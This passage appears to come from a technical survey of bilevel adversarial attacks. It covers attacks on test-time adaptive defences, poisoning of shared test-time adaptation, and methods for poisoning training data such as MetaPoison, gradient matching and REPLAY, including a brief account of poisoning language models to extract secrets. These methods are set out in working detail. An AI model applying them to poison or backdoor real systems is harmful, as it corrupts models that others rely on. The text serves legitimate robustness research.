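$$\max_{U} \; L_a\big(\Gamma(U),\, U\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \Gamma(U) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_d(\theta, D, U)$$

*U* is the attacked batch, which has to stay within the perturbation limit, and *D* is the labelled training data. The defender's algorithm Γ trains on both and returns a model θ. The attacker's loss *L*ₐ measures that model's error on *U* against the true labels. Ordinary PGD on a fixed model computes only the direct term of the hypergradient. The other term describes how the model changes when the batch changes. An attacker who ignores it can easily find a batch that fools the current model, but the defence then trains on that batch and produces a different model, which the batch may not fool.

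Chen and colleagues add that Γ may be random and far from differentiable. The second claim fits RMC, whose set of neighbours changes in jumps, and is practically true of a DANN defence with its 78,000 or so updates. It is too strong for DENT, whose six updates are smooth. Chen and colleagues never differentiate through the training in their attacks, so they do not need Γ to be differentiable. This is equivalent to setting *K* = 0 in truncated backpropagation, which keeps only the direct effect. They learn about the defender's response by running the defence again.

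### The Fixed Point Attack

The Fixed Point Attack adapts an earlier method for tuning training settings. It alternates between attacking and adapting:

1. Start with the original model, *F*₀.
2. Hold the current model *F*ᵢ fixed and use PGD to find a batch *U*ᵢ that fools it.
3. Run the defence on *U*ᵢ to get the next model, *F*ᵢ₊₁.
4. Record the loss of *F*ᵢ₊₁ on *U*ᵢ, which is what the attacker would really achieve with this batch.
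5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return the batch with the highest recorded loss.

With a single round, this is a transfer attack from the original model. With more rounds, the attacker hopes to find a batch that also fools the model trained on it. But nothing in the procedure favours such a batch, because step 2 uses only the model from the previous round.

An invented example shows how the attack can cycle without making progress. Suppose the attacker can make three kinds of change, A, B and C, with the following success rates.

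| Change | Original model | Model adapted to A | Model adapted to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Suppose also that C still succeeds 60 per cent of the time after the defence has adapted to C. The Fixed Point Attack begins with A, and the defence adapts until A works only 10 per cent of the time. The attack then switches to B, the defence adapts to B, and the attack switches back to A. It never tries C, because some other change always works better against the latest model. However many rounds it runs, it reports a success rate of 10 per cent, even though C would have succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

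### The Greedy Model Space Attack

Adversarial images often transfer between models, so Chen and colleagues look for one batch that fools a whole family of models, which they call a model space. Their objective is

$$\max_{U} \; \min_{\bar{U} \in \mathcal{N}(U)} \; L_a\big(\Gamma(\bar{U}),\, U\big)$$

where 𝒩(*U*) is a set of batches close to *U*. The batch that the attacker submits no longer has to be the one the defence trained on, which loosens the coupling between the two levels. The new objective is also cautious. Since *U* belongs to its own neighbourhood, the minimum can't exceed the loss that *U* causes in the real, deterministic defence, so a batch that scores well here does at least as well there.

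Training a model for every nearby batch would take far too long, so the Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) reuses the models it has already produced. It follows the Fixed Point Attack, except that in step 2 it attacks all the models from *F*₀ to *F*ᵢ together. GMSA-AVG maximises their average loss, and GMSA-MIN maximises the lowest loss among them. Earlier batches need not be close to the current one, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the attacker still has to score each batch on the real defence.

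In the invented example, both versions choose A, then B, then C. By the third round, C has an average success rate of 70 per cent over the three models, compared with 63 for A and 60 for B. Its lowest rate on any one model is also 70 per cent, compared with 10 for both A and B.

GMSA needs more computation per round than the Fixed Point Attack. With ten rounds of 100 PGD steps, the Fixed Point Attack needs 1,000 gradients per image and GMSA-AVG needs 5,500. GMSA-MIN is harder to optimise, so Chen and colleagues also increase its number of steps in proportion to the number of models, for a total of 38,500 model evaluations. Against a defence that retrains a whole network, GMSA still takes relatively little computation, because it runs the training only ten times, far less often than PGD with exact gradients would.

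### What the attacks did to each defence

The table gives robust accuracy under five attacks. The two transfer attacks use images computed on a static network. The perturbation limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

| Defence | Underlying or comparison network alone | AutoAttack, transferred | PGD, transferred | Fixed Point Attack | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
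| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 42.5% | 39.6% |
| DENT+, adversarially trained network | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| DANN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| DANN, MNIST | 0.0% | 97.6% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 6.2% |
| Adversarial retraining, CIFAR-10 | 45.3% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% | 57.8% |

#### RMC

On an ordinary network, RMC classified 93.1 per cent of clean images correctly and 97.6 per cent of the images altered by PGD. ATAC was also more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and the cause is probably similar. An attack on the original network changes an image in a way that depends on its true class, and RMC's collection contains images that the defender attacked in much the same way, stored with their correct labels. RMC's inventors had tested it with images computed on the original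 network and on the model left over from the previous input. Neither attack takes into account how RMC will adapt to the new image.

The Fixed Point Attack alone reduced accuracy to 8.5 per cent, and the more elaborate attack lowered it almost no further. With an adversarially trained network, RMC did worse than the network alone. Its accuracy under GMSA-MIN over five runs was 39.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 43.6 per cent for the static network. The drop was much larger on MNIST, from 87.7 to 58.8 per cent.

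#### DENT

Chen and colleagues tested DENT+ on seven adversarially trained networks, using 1,000 images. When they ran AutoAttack directly on the defended model, as DENT+'s inventors had done, DENT+ seemed to add between 21 and 27 points. Under the strongest attack on each network, the gain was at most 2.4 points, and on one network DENT+ lost 0.6 points.

PGD on the static network, followed by transfer, matched the Fixed Point Attack and GMSA to within about a point, so this result did not require a bilevel attack. It depended instead on the attacker's choice of loss. For each image, Chen and colleagues ran PGD 14 times, five times towards any wrong class and once towards each of the nine wrong classes, and kept the adversarial image with the highest probability for a wrong class. DENT makes the network more confident in what it already predicts, so it probably reinforces a confident error,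 whereas an image only just across the decision boundary may return to the correct side.

Wang and colleagues had also tried a transfer attack on DENT. Their AutoAttack images reduced one adversarially trained network to 42.0 per cent accuracy without DENT and 50.0 per cent with it, which they took as evidence that moving last is an advantage. They also put a single attacked image among 15 clean ones to weaken the adaptation, and DENT again did better than the static network. Both tests were sensible ideas for adaptive attacks, but neither involved searching for confident errors.

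#### DANN

GMSA was decisive against only one of these defences, the domain-adversarial network. An evaluator who stopped at the Fixed Point Attack would have measured 54.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than 14 points above an adversarially trained network, and might have reported that the defence worked. GMSA-AVG reduced the accuracy to 5.5 per cent.

On MNIST, only GMSA-MIN worked. An attack can raise the average loss by doing extremely well against a few models while failing against the rest, but this does not raise the minimum loss. GMSA-AVG did slightly better on CIFAR-10, so an evaluator should run both.

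#### URejectron

Chen and colleagues tested URejectron on ten classes of German traffic signs with a ResNet-18 network. Each test set was half normal images and half adversarial ones. URejectron worked as intended against images made with PGD at a limit of 8/255. It failed against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small changes measured by Euclidean distance. Those images passed the discriminator, and the classifier mislabelled many of them. The changes were probably too faint for the discriminator to learn, even though its training data included the attacked images.

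URejectron also refused every normal image after Chen and colleagues brightened them slightly, although the classifier would have labelled 98.9 per cent of them correctly. The guarantee does not cover this case because it limits refusals only for clean images from the original source, but such a system would still be hard to use outdoors. These were plain transfer attacks, so a method that accounted for the discriminator's training might do more damage.

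#### Retraining with fresh randomness

The last row of the table shows the encouraging result mentioned earlier, a gain of almost nine points from adversarially retraining a network for each batch with fresh random numbers. The gain on MNIST was similar, from 86.6 to 94.3 per cent.

This gain probably doesn't come from adapting to the input. The ten networks the attacker uses to compute the images don't depend on the attacked batch, so the two levels of the problem can be solved separately. An ordinary adversarially trained network whose weights the attacker had never seen should do about as well against the same attack. The experiment therefore seems to measure how much hiding the weights helps, and a defender could get the same benefit by training many networks in advance and using a new one for each batch.

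The earlier version of the work has a defence that does use the batch. Chen and colleagues combined adversarial training with a penalty that makes the network represent training and test images similarly, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.06 to 53.53 per cent under their strongest attacks. They also proved that there are learning problems in which a learner that sees the test inputs can be robust to some degree while no fixed model can. Such defences are therefore possible in principle, but the proof doesn't provide a way to build one for photographs. Chen and colleagues also warn that their method needs a great deal of computation.

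### Attacking other people's inputs

Many systems adapt to their test inputs for reasons unrelated to security. Test-time adaptation helps a classifier handle fog, blur or a different camera. DENT is based on one such method, TENT, which also minimises entropy. If several users share the adapted model, an attacker can change the labels it assigns to images the attacker has not modified.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with the Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker adds a few malicious images to a batch so that the model misclassifies a chosen clean image, or as many clean images as possible. A third version targets one image but keeps the predictions for the other clean images correct, to avoid notice.

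The effect comes mainly from batch normalisation. Many adaptation methods recompute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each internal signal from the current batch, then replace every value *z* by (*z* − μ)/σ. Suppose a signal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over 190 clean images, and an attacker adds ten malicious images, 5 per cent of the final batch, that each give it the value 20. The mean over all 200 images becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 4.5. These figures are used to normalise every image in the batch, so a value of 2 from a clean image becomes about 0.2, whereas it would have stayed at 2 without the malicious images.

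Wu and colleagues write the attack as a bilevel problem whose inner loop updates the normalisation parameters, but they drop most of the inner problem. The mean and standard deviation have explicit formulas, so they backpropagate through these exactly, without unrolling an inner optimisation. TENT and similar methods also take a gradient step on the scale and shift parameters, usually a single short one. In most experiments Wu and colleagues therefore treat these parameters as unchanged, which saves computation and avoids gradients they found inconsistent. It also means the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method is in use. This shortcut depends on batch normalisation. Without such layers, the images influence each other only through the parameter update, so the attack has to include it.

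When malicious images made up 5 per cent of the batch, targeted attacks succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added noise, blur and weather effects. The experiments assume a strong attacker, who knows the model's current parameters and can read the other users' images, as a malicious insider might. Most of them also set no limit on how much the attacker could perturb the malicious images. Wu and colleagues suggest defending the model by starting from an adversarially trained network and by mixing the batch's statistics with those from training, which limits how far a few images can shift the statistics.

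Later attacks need less access. *TePA* (2024) prepares its images on a substitute model, and they transfer to several adaptation methods. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, where many clients share a model and each personalises it at test time.

### An attack with a trigger

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, aim to make the adapted model assign every image that carries a trigger, such as small patches in the corners or a faint wave pattern, to one target class while classifying other images normally. Earlier targeted attacks tend to cause similar clean images to be misclassified as the target class too, which produces a suspicious surge in that class. The attacker knows the model's architecture and its weights before adaptation, but not the adaptation method, the adapted weights or other users' images.

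The attacker cannot access the real batch, so they train the attack on batches made from their own images. In each of 500 iterations, the attack randomly assigns between 5 and 20 per cent of a batch as stand-in victims, which carry the trigger, and between 40 and 60 per cent as supporting images, which carry the perturbations being learned. The rest stay clean. One loss pushes the predictions for the victims towards the target class, and another, the stealth loss, penalises any change in the predictions for the clean images. Nguyen and Nguyen call this meta-learning and describe it as simulating the adaptation.

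The simulation is partial because the attack computes both losses on the initial model and never updates the parameters. Its gradients reach the supporting images through the batch's shared mean and standard deviation, as in the Distribution Invading Attack. It therefore differentiates through the recomputed statistics but not through any of the defender's optimiser steps. It adds training over many random batches, so that the perturbations also work alongside images the attacker hasn't seen.

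The two losses conflict almost all the time. Their gradients pointed in opposing directions in 99.9 per cent of iterations, and simply adding them reduced the success rate from 87 to 38 per cent. Nguyen and Nguyen give priority to the attack. If *a* is the gradient of the attack loss and *c* that of the stealth loss, they choose the update direction *d* by solving

$$\max_{d} \; \min_{0 \le w \le 1} \; \big(wa + (1-w)c\big)^{\top} d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - a\|_M \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|a\|$$

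The norm ‖·‖_M is at least as large as ordinary length, and it assigns extra length to movement from *a* towards *c* when the two disagree. Since *d* stays within a distance of ½‖*a*‖ from *a*, its inner product with *a* is at least ½‖*a*‖², so a small enough step always reduces the attack loss. The projection onto the perturbation limit can break this guarantee, but in practice only about 3 per cent of the updates failed to reduce the loss.

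With this rule, the attack succeeded 91 per cent of the time, averaged over five adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger. The benefit for stealth is less clear. The attack avoided the surge in the target class, but it did only about as well as an attack that ignored stealth on the two main measures of stealth, which track changes in entropy and in consistency under small image alterations.

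Across datasets and triggers, success was mostly between 80 and 97 per cent on the main networks, though it fell to 67 per cent for one combination on CIFAR-100-C. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, it ranged from 37 to 76 per cent. The attacker also needs a large share of each batch. In the main tests, the attacker controlled half of every batch and had a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual one. Success averaged about 60 per cent when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10 and 50 per cent, and about 38 per cent when the share was usually close to 10 per cent. The Distribution Invading Attack achieved more with a smaller share, but its attacker could see the other images and submit anything.

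Nguyen and Nguyen also tried several defences. Filters that discard images with high-entropy predictions did not help, because the malicious images had lower entropy than the clean ones. MedBN replaces the batch mean with the median, whose derivative is zero for every image except the one in the middle. The attacker avoids this obstacle by computing the perturbations on the original model, which uses ordinary batch normalisation. About 80 per cent of these attacks still succeeded against MedBN.

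CoTTA, an adaptation method that averages the model's weights over many updates, was much more effective, reducing the attack's success rate to about 13 per cent. Applying blurs, crops and flips to the malicious images raised the rate back to 41 per cent, probably because the images' influence became consistent enough to survive the averaging. The attack ignored the parameter updates, which may matter most for CoTTA. An attacker who knew about the averaging could simulate a series of updates and backpropagate through the last few, but Nguyen and Nguyen did not try this.

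## Differentiating through a training run to poison it

Most test-time adaptation methods make only a few small updates to a trained model, but a poisoner has to account for the whole training run. In *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), the victim trains for 200 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 125, which takes 80,000 updates. The altered images appear in every epoch, so computing the exact gradient of their effect requires backpropagating through nearly all of these updates.

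### The poisoning problem

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the problem as

$$\max_{u \in U} \; L\big(D_{\text{val}}, v^*(u)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad v^*(u) \in \arg\min_v \; G\big(D_{\text{clean}} \cup u,\; v\big)$$

Here *u* is the set of poisoned examples, *v* is the model's weights and *G* is the victim's training loss. The attacker measures the loss *L* on clean validation data, which stand in for the inputs the model will receive later. An attacker who lacks the victim's data or model can solve the same problem with substitute data or a substitute model and hope that the poison transfers to the victim's model.

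This is an indiscriminate attack, meant to lower overall accuracy. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one test image and a wrong label, and minimises the loss for that label. The model still works normally on other images, which makes the attack hard to notice. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image also keeps its correct label and changes only slightly, so someone checking the data is unlikely to see anything wrong. Backdoor attacks also alter the training data, but the attacker must later add a trigger to the test image.

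The full gradient takes a lot of computation because every training update contains a gradient, which the backward pass has to differentiate again. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate that this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. They add that storing every intermediate value would take terabytes even for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Adversarial training requires still more computation because each update also includes an attack.

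### Exact solutions for small models

Early poisoning attacks used implicit differentiation instead of differentiating through the training run. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, these attacks covered support vector machines, logistic regression and some forms of linear regression, but only with two classes.

For the simplest models, the attacker can even write the trained weights as a formula. Suppose a victim fits a line *y* = *vx* to 99 clean points at *x* = 1, *y* = 1, and the attacker adds one point at *x* = 10 with a label *u*. Least squares gives

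$$v^*(u) = \frac{99 + 10u}{199}$$

The derivative is 10/199 for every *u*, and a label of −9.9 reduces the slope from 1 to 0. One bad point in a hundred ruins the model, but a defender who plotted the data would spot it at once.

The strength of the attack depends heavily on how accurately the attacker solves the inner problem. Grazzi and colleagues compared six bilevel solvers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attacker could alter 9,000 of the 45,000 training images, each by at most 5 in Euclidean length, to lower the accuracy of a linear classifier. A penalty on large weights gave the inner problem a single smooth minimum. Each solver was limited to two million gradients and Hessian-vector products on single examples. Grazzi and colleagues tried 200 random settings for each solver, then trained a classifier on the poisoned data for 1,000 steps to measure its accuracy.

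| Solver | Inner steps per outer update, best setting | Test accuracy, best setting | Test accuracy, average of ten best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochBiO | 418 | 76.78% | 79.97% |
| Amigo | 155 | 78.01% | 79.29% |
| BSGM, by Grazzi and colleagues | 287 | 78.05% | 80.90% |
| ALSET†, using all the data at each step | 1 | 83.03% | 86.13% |
| ALSET† | 1 | 90.75% | 90.66% |
| ALSET | 1 | 90.89% | 90.99% |

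The three solvers that took many inner steps did about equally well. The others took one inner step at a time, starting from the previous solution, and produced weaker attacks. Noise explains much of the gap, since ALSET† improved by almost eight points when it used all the training data instead of batches of 90. The comparison has no row for a classifier trained on clean digits, so it ranks the solvers without measuring the total damage.

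### Running the training backwards

Implicit differentiation is much less suitable for neural networks, because their training seldom ends at an exact minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore adapted back-gradient optimisation, a method for tuning training settings. It computes the gradient in reverse mode, undoing the updates from last to first to recover the earlier weights instead of storing them. Memory use then does not grow with the length of training, and the only requirement is that the victim's algorithm updates its weights smoothly.

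Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on spam filtering, malware detection and handwritten digits. They found that a small fraction of poisoned examples could do severe damage, and that poison computed for one learning algorithm could also harm others. Deep networks were more resistant, and Huang and colleagues report that the 2017 attack failed against them when it unrolled between 60 and 200 steps.

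Undoing an update exactly is also difficult. To reverse a plain gradient step, the attacker needs the gradient at the earlier weights, which are unknown. Some optimisers with momentum keep enough information to recover those weights, but rounding errors grow during the reversal. If each training step halves the distance between two nearby sets of weights, each reversed step doubles any error, and thirty reversed steps multiply it by about a billion. Engstrom and colleagues rejected reversal for both reasons.

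### MetaPoison's many short views

Huang and colleagues gave up on following the whole run. Their attack is targeted and clean-label. To make the victim classify one particular bird as a dog, for instance, they alter 500 training images of dogs, or 1 per cent of the data. Each colour value may change by up to 8/255, on top of a slight shift in the colours. Starting from a partly trained surrogate model with weights *v*₀, they look two updates ahead:

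$$v_1 = v_0 - \alpha \nabla_v G(u, v_0), \qquad v_2 = v_1 - \alpha \nabla_v G(u, v_1), \qquad u \leftarrow u - \beta \nabla_u F(v_2)$$

*F* is the loss for the label the attacker wants, so the attacker lowers it. The last formula is a simplified version of the outer step. In practice, Huang and colleagues use the Adam optimiser and project the images back inside the limits.

The attack averages this loss over 24 surrogate models, each at a different stage of training. After each outer update to the poison, every surrogate trains for one more pass over clean data, and any that reaches the last stage starts again from new random weights. The attack makes 60 outer updates.

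The victims then trained from scratch, starting from their own random weights. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded between 40 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. With half as many poisoned images, it also succeeded more than 15 per cent of the time on Google's AutoML service, which hides its network and training method.

#### Why one exact gradient is not enough

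The attacker does not know the victim's initial weights or the order of its training batches. If ξ stands for these random choices, the attacker's real problem is

$$\min_{u \in U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[F\big(v_T(u, \xi)\big)\big]$$

The gradient through one training run is exact for only one value of ξ. An attacker who follows it repeatedly may find changes that exploit the peculiarities of that run and have no effect on another. When Huang and colleagues used a single surrogate, the poison fitted that network at that stage of training and failed on new ones. The remedy is to average gradients over several values of ξ, as EOT averages over the randomness of a purifier. Each gradient looks only two training steps ahead, which keeps the computation small enough for this to be practical.

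The poison also does not have to succeed within two training steps. Five hundred altered images seen over 200 passes give the attacker 100,000 chances to push the weights slightly in the intended direction. On the scale Huang and colleagues use, a loss below zero means the target is mislabelled as the attacker wants. During one attack, the average loss two steps ahead fell from about 9 to about 4 within 25 outer updates, then levelled off well above zero. Yet victims trained on the poison kept getting worse for up to 200 outer updates. The attacker therefore has to train some victims to judge the poison, rather than rely on its look-ahead loss.

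In further tests, success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new weights raised the success rate from 51 to 60 per cent, but with 100 victims that difference could be chance. Looking one step ahead was clearly too little, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve was slightly better.

Huang and colleagues justify looking only a few steps ahead partly by the exponential error bound of Shaban and colleagues, but that bound does not cover an inner loop that is cut short, as MetaPoison's is. MetaPoison's experiments are better support. They show no sign of short-horizon bias between two and nine steps, although nine is still far fewer than 80,000.

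### Gradient matching without unrolling

Attackers could also avoid the bilevel problem by replacing it with a rule of thumb. The best known is feature collision, which alters a training image until the network represents it almost exactly like the target image. This works when the victim only fine-tunes an existing network, but training from scratch changes the internal representation, so the network no longer represents the two images alike. In the test by Huang and colleagues, feature collision never succeeded against networks trained from scratch.

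Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a rule that survives training from scratch. Let *g*(*u*) be the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned images. After one plain training step of size α along it, the attacker's loss is approximately

$$F\big(v - \alpha g(u)\big) \approx F(v) - \alpha\, \nabla F(v)^{\top} g(u)$$

The step therefore helps the attacker if *g*(*u*) points in the same direction as ∇*F*(*v*). Geiping and colleagues take one trained, clean network, keep its weights fixed, and change the poison to minimise

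$$1 - \frac{\nabla F(v)^{\top} g(u)}{\|\nabla F(v)\|\; \|g(u)\|}$$

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The attacker must differentiate *g*(*u*) with respect to the pixels, which takes one second derivative, but never simulates a training update. The calculation also uses only the poisoned images and the target, whereas MetaPoison processes the clean images too.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the victim's steps are small enough, ordinary training also leads to a stationary point of the attacker's loss. The alignment condition is strong, since the attack aligns the gradients at only one set of weights. But in a test on a ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while on clean data it was negative except at the start.

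The main practical obstacle was the victim's data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips training images. It reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 32.5 per cent. When Geiping and colleagues applied similar random changes while computing the poison, and differentiated through them, the success rate rose to 91.25 per cent.

With 1 per cent of the data poisoned and a perturbation limit of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90 per cent of the time against a ResNet-18, compared with 42.5 per cent for MetaPoison. Five people worked on both attacks, so the comparison is not between rivals. Gradient matching needs far less computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes as much work as about 8,900 passes over the training data, or more than 40 complete training runs of 200 passes each. On ImageNet, they estimate that MetaPoison would take over 500 days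 on one graphics card, while gradient matching took less than four hours. Gradient matching succeeded 80 per cent of the time against a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with 0.05 per cent of the images poisoned and a limit of 8/255.

This result is hard to reconcile with MetaPoison's finding that a single look-ahead step is too few, because gradient matching is close to a one-step method. Gradient matching also differs from MetaPoison in its normalised gradients, fully trained surrogate and eight restarts, among other things, and the published tests do not isolate which of these differences matters. The attack's success also depends on the surrogate's design. On a benchmark with a limit of 8/255, poison computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45 per cent of trials against the same type of network but only 8 per cent against VGG11, an older design. Computing the poison on six networks of three types raised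 the success rate against VGG11 to 35 per cent.

### REPLAY and the gradient of a whole run

Engstrom and colleagues returned to the exact gradient, which they call a metagradient. Their algorithm, REPLAY, applies checkpointing recursively. It divides the training run into *k* segments and stores only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, divides it into *k* parts in the same way, and repeats this until it holds *k* consecutive states. It backpropagates through these states, discards them, and moves to the preceding part of the run.

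For *T* updates, REPLAY stores on the order of *k* log*ₖ* *T* states and runs the training 1 + log*ₖ* *T* times. With *k* = 10, the earlier ten-million-weight network with 78,000 updates would require storing about 50 states, or 2 gigabytes instead of 3 terabytes, and running the training about six times. As with any checkpointing, the reruns have to repeat the original random draws, including the order of the data. Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY on models with up to two billion parameters.

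#### Making training smooth

An exact gradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training, many of the gradients were infinite. This can happen because the chain rule multiplies together the matrices *A* from every update. If each one stretched the same direction by 1 per cent, 10,000 updates would stretch it by a factor of about 10⁴³, which is more than an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can hold. A finite gradient is also unhelpful if a tiny change to the data changes it completely.

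They therefore measure how smoothly the trained weights respond to the data. They choose a random direction, move the training data along it by *h* and by 2*h*, and train three models that differ in nothing else. If *vᵢ*(0), *vᵢ*(*h*) and *vᵢ*(2*h*) are the values of weight *i* in the three models, the score is

$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_i d_i \; \mathrm{sign}\big(v_i(h) - v_i(0)\big)\; \mathrm{sign}\big(v_i(2h) - v_i(h)\big)}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = |v_i(2h) - v_i(0)|$$

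A score of 1 means that every weight that moved kept moving in the same direction. Standard training scored poorly. Wider networks, batch normalisation placed before the activations instead of after them, and a scaled-down final layer all raised the score but slightly reduced accuracy. Gradient ascent on the validation loss worked much better on the smoother versions.

#### The accuracy-lowering experiment

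Engstrom and colleagues tested the gradient with an indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5 per cent) and their labels, so this is not a clean-label attack. The altered images only had to remain valid images, so a person might notice the changes. At each outer update, the researchers trained a new ResNet-9 for 12 passes, computed the gradient of the validation loss through the entire run, and moved the poisoned data by the sign of that gradient.

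Test accuracy fell from 92 to 78 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues compare this with Gradient Cancelling, which they describe as the best earlier attack. Gradient Cancelling first finds weights that perform badly, then looks for data that would make training settle on them. It lowered accuracy by less than one point in their test, and the claim of an order-of-magnitude improvement rests on this comparison. Its inventors had reported a larger drop, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own rule that poisoned images must have valid pixel values. Their attack is strong even without the comparison, since the drop in percentage points is more than five times the percentage of data altered.

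A real attacker cannot make the victim use a smooth version of training, so Engstrom and colleagues also tested the same poison in a standard training run. Accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent, which was most of the damage seen in the smooth run, although the two runs used closely related networks.

This success is consistent with MetaPoison's case for short unrolls. Every outer update used new random weights and a new data order, so the attack followed an exact gradient for a different ξ each time and averaged over them as it went. The overfitting that Huang and colleagues saw probably came more from reusing one network than from unrolling too many steps. Short unrolls and gradient matching still need less computation than differentiating through the full run, but no one seems to have compared all three on the same task.

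### Uses in 2026

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) attack models that predict a number, from linear regression to deep networks, by following the hypergradient through the training steps. Earlier attacks on regression tended to produce extreme points, like the label of −9.9 in the example above, which many defences can reject. The new attack adds a second objective that penalises points likely to be detected. Each point then does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically supply these extra points when the data come from many identical sensors with the same weakness.

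The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and computes the poison on an undefended model. The poison got past existing defences, some of which left the model worse off than no defence. An attack that took the defence into account could be stronger.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) applies an idea close to gradient matching to language models. The attack aims to make a model memorise a secret in its training data so that the attacker can extract it later. An attacker who controlled training could do this by raising the model's loss on strings similar to the secret. An attacker who controls only some of the data writes training examples whose ordinary gradients push the weights in the same direction.

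Defenders can also use poison. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the operator of a physical system alters its data so that an eavesdropper who trains on the data gets a poor model. The operator cannot see the eavesdropper's model, so it computes the changes from the gradients of 30 other models. These changes did more damage than Gaussian noise of the same size, even when the operator concentrated them on a small part of the data.

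## Attacking training that has a defence built in

A defender who suspects that some training data are poisoned can try to limit the damage by penalising large weights, removing outliers or, when the data form a graph, having the model learn which connections to rely on. Each measure changes the inner problem, so poison computed for ordinary training may fail, but that failure does not prove that the defence works.

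### Regularisation tuned on trusted data

L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector to the training loss, which makes it harder for a few extreme points to change the model substantially. But in 2015, Xiao and colleagues found that regularised linear classifiers were still highly vulnerable to poisoning. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) traced that result to the assumption that the penalty's strength stays fixed however much poison the data contain. A developer who tunes the strength on a small set of trusted data would choose a different value when the training data were poisoned.

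They therefore include the tuning in the attack. With *u* for the poisoned points and *v* for the model's weights, their worst case is

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \max_{u \in U} \; L\big(D_{\text{val}}, v^*(u, \lambda)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad v^*(u, \lambda) \in \arg\min_v \; G\big(D_{\text{clean}} \cup u,\; v\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} e^{\lambda} \|v\|^2$$

The defender chooses λ to lower the loss on the trusted data *D*_val, and the attacker chooses *u* to raise it. The attacker knows the trusted data but cannot alter them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call the problem multiobjective because, in the general version, the attacker's objective can differ from the defender's, such as the error on particular inputs.

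The earlier line-fitting example shows why the attacker has to anticipate the tuning. The victim fits *y* = *vx* to 99 clean points at *x* = 1, *y* = 1 and one poisoned point at *x* = 10 with label *u*, which must lie between 0 and 100. With a penalty of strength μ, the slope is (99 + 10*u*)/(199 + μ). An attacker who assumes no penalty chooses *u* = 100, which raises the slope from 1 to 5.5. But a defender who tunes the penalty on trusted data will choose μ = 900 and recover a slope of 1. An attacker who anticipates this chooses *u* = 0, which lowers the slope to 0.50. The defender cannot repair this, because a penalty can only shrink the slope further. The squared error on a clean point is then 0.25, whereas the first attacker expected 20.

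The order of the two choices also matters. The formula puts the minimisation on the outside, as if the defender had to fix λ before seeing the poison. In the example, the best choice for such a defender is μ = 400, which still lets the attacker cause a squared error of 0.70. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' algorithm doesn't strictly follow either order. At each outer iteration it computes both hypergradients in reverse mode through a shortened training run, then moves the poison to raise the loss and λ to lower it. At best, it finds a point where neither side can gain from a small change.

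The experiments used logistic regression on three two-class image problems, with 512 training images, 171 trusted images and up to 85 poisoned points. With the penalty λ fixed at the value that worked best on clean data, much as in the 2015 study, the attack greatly increased the test error. A very large fixed penalty almost neutralised the attack but made the classifier noticeably worse when there was no poison. Tuning λ instead of fixing it avoided most of this trade-off. The tuned classifier did as well without poison as the one with λ fixed at its best clean-data value, and its error rose only moderately under attack. The learned penalty grew with the share of poison.

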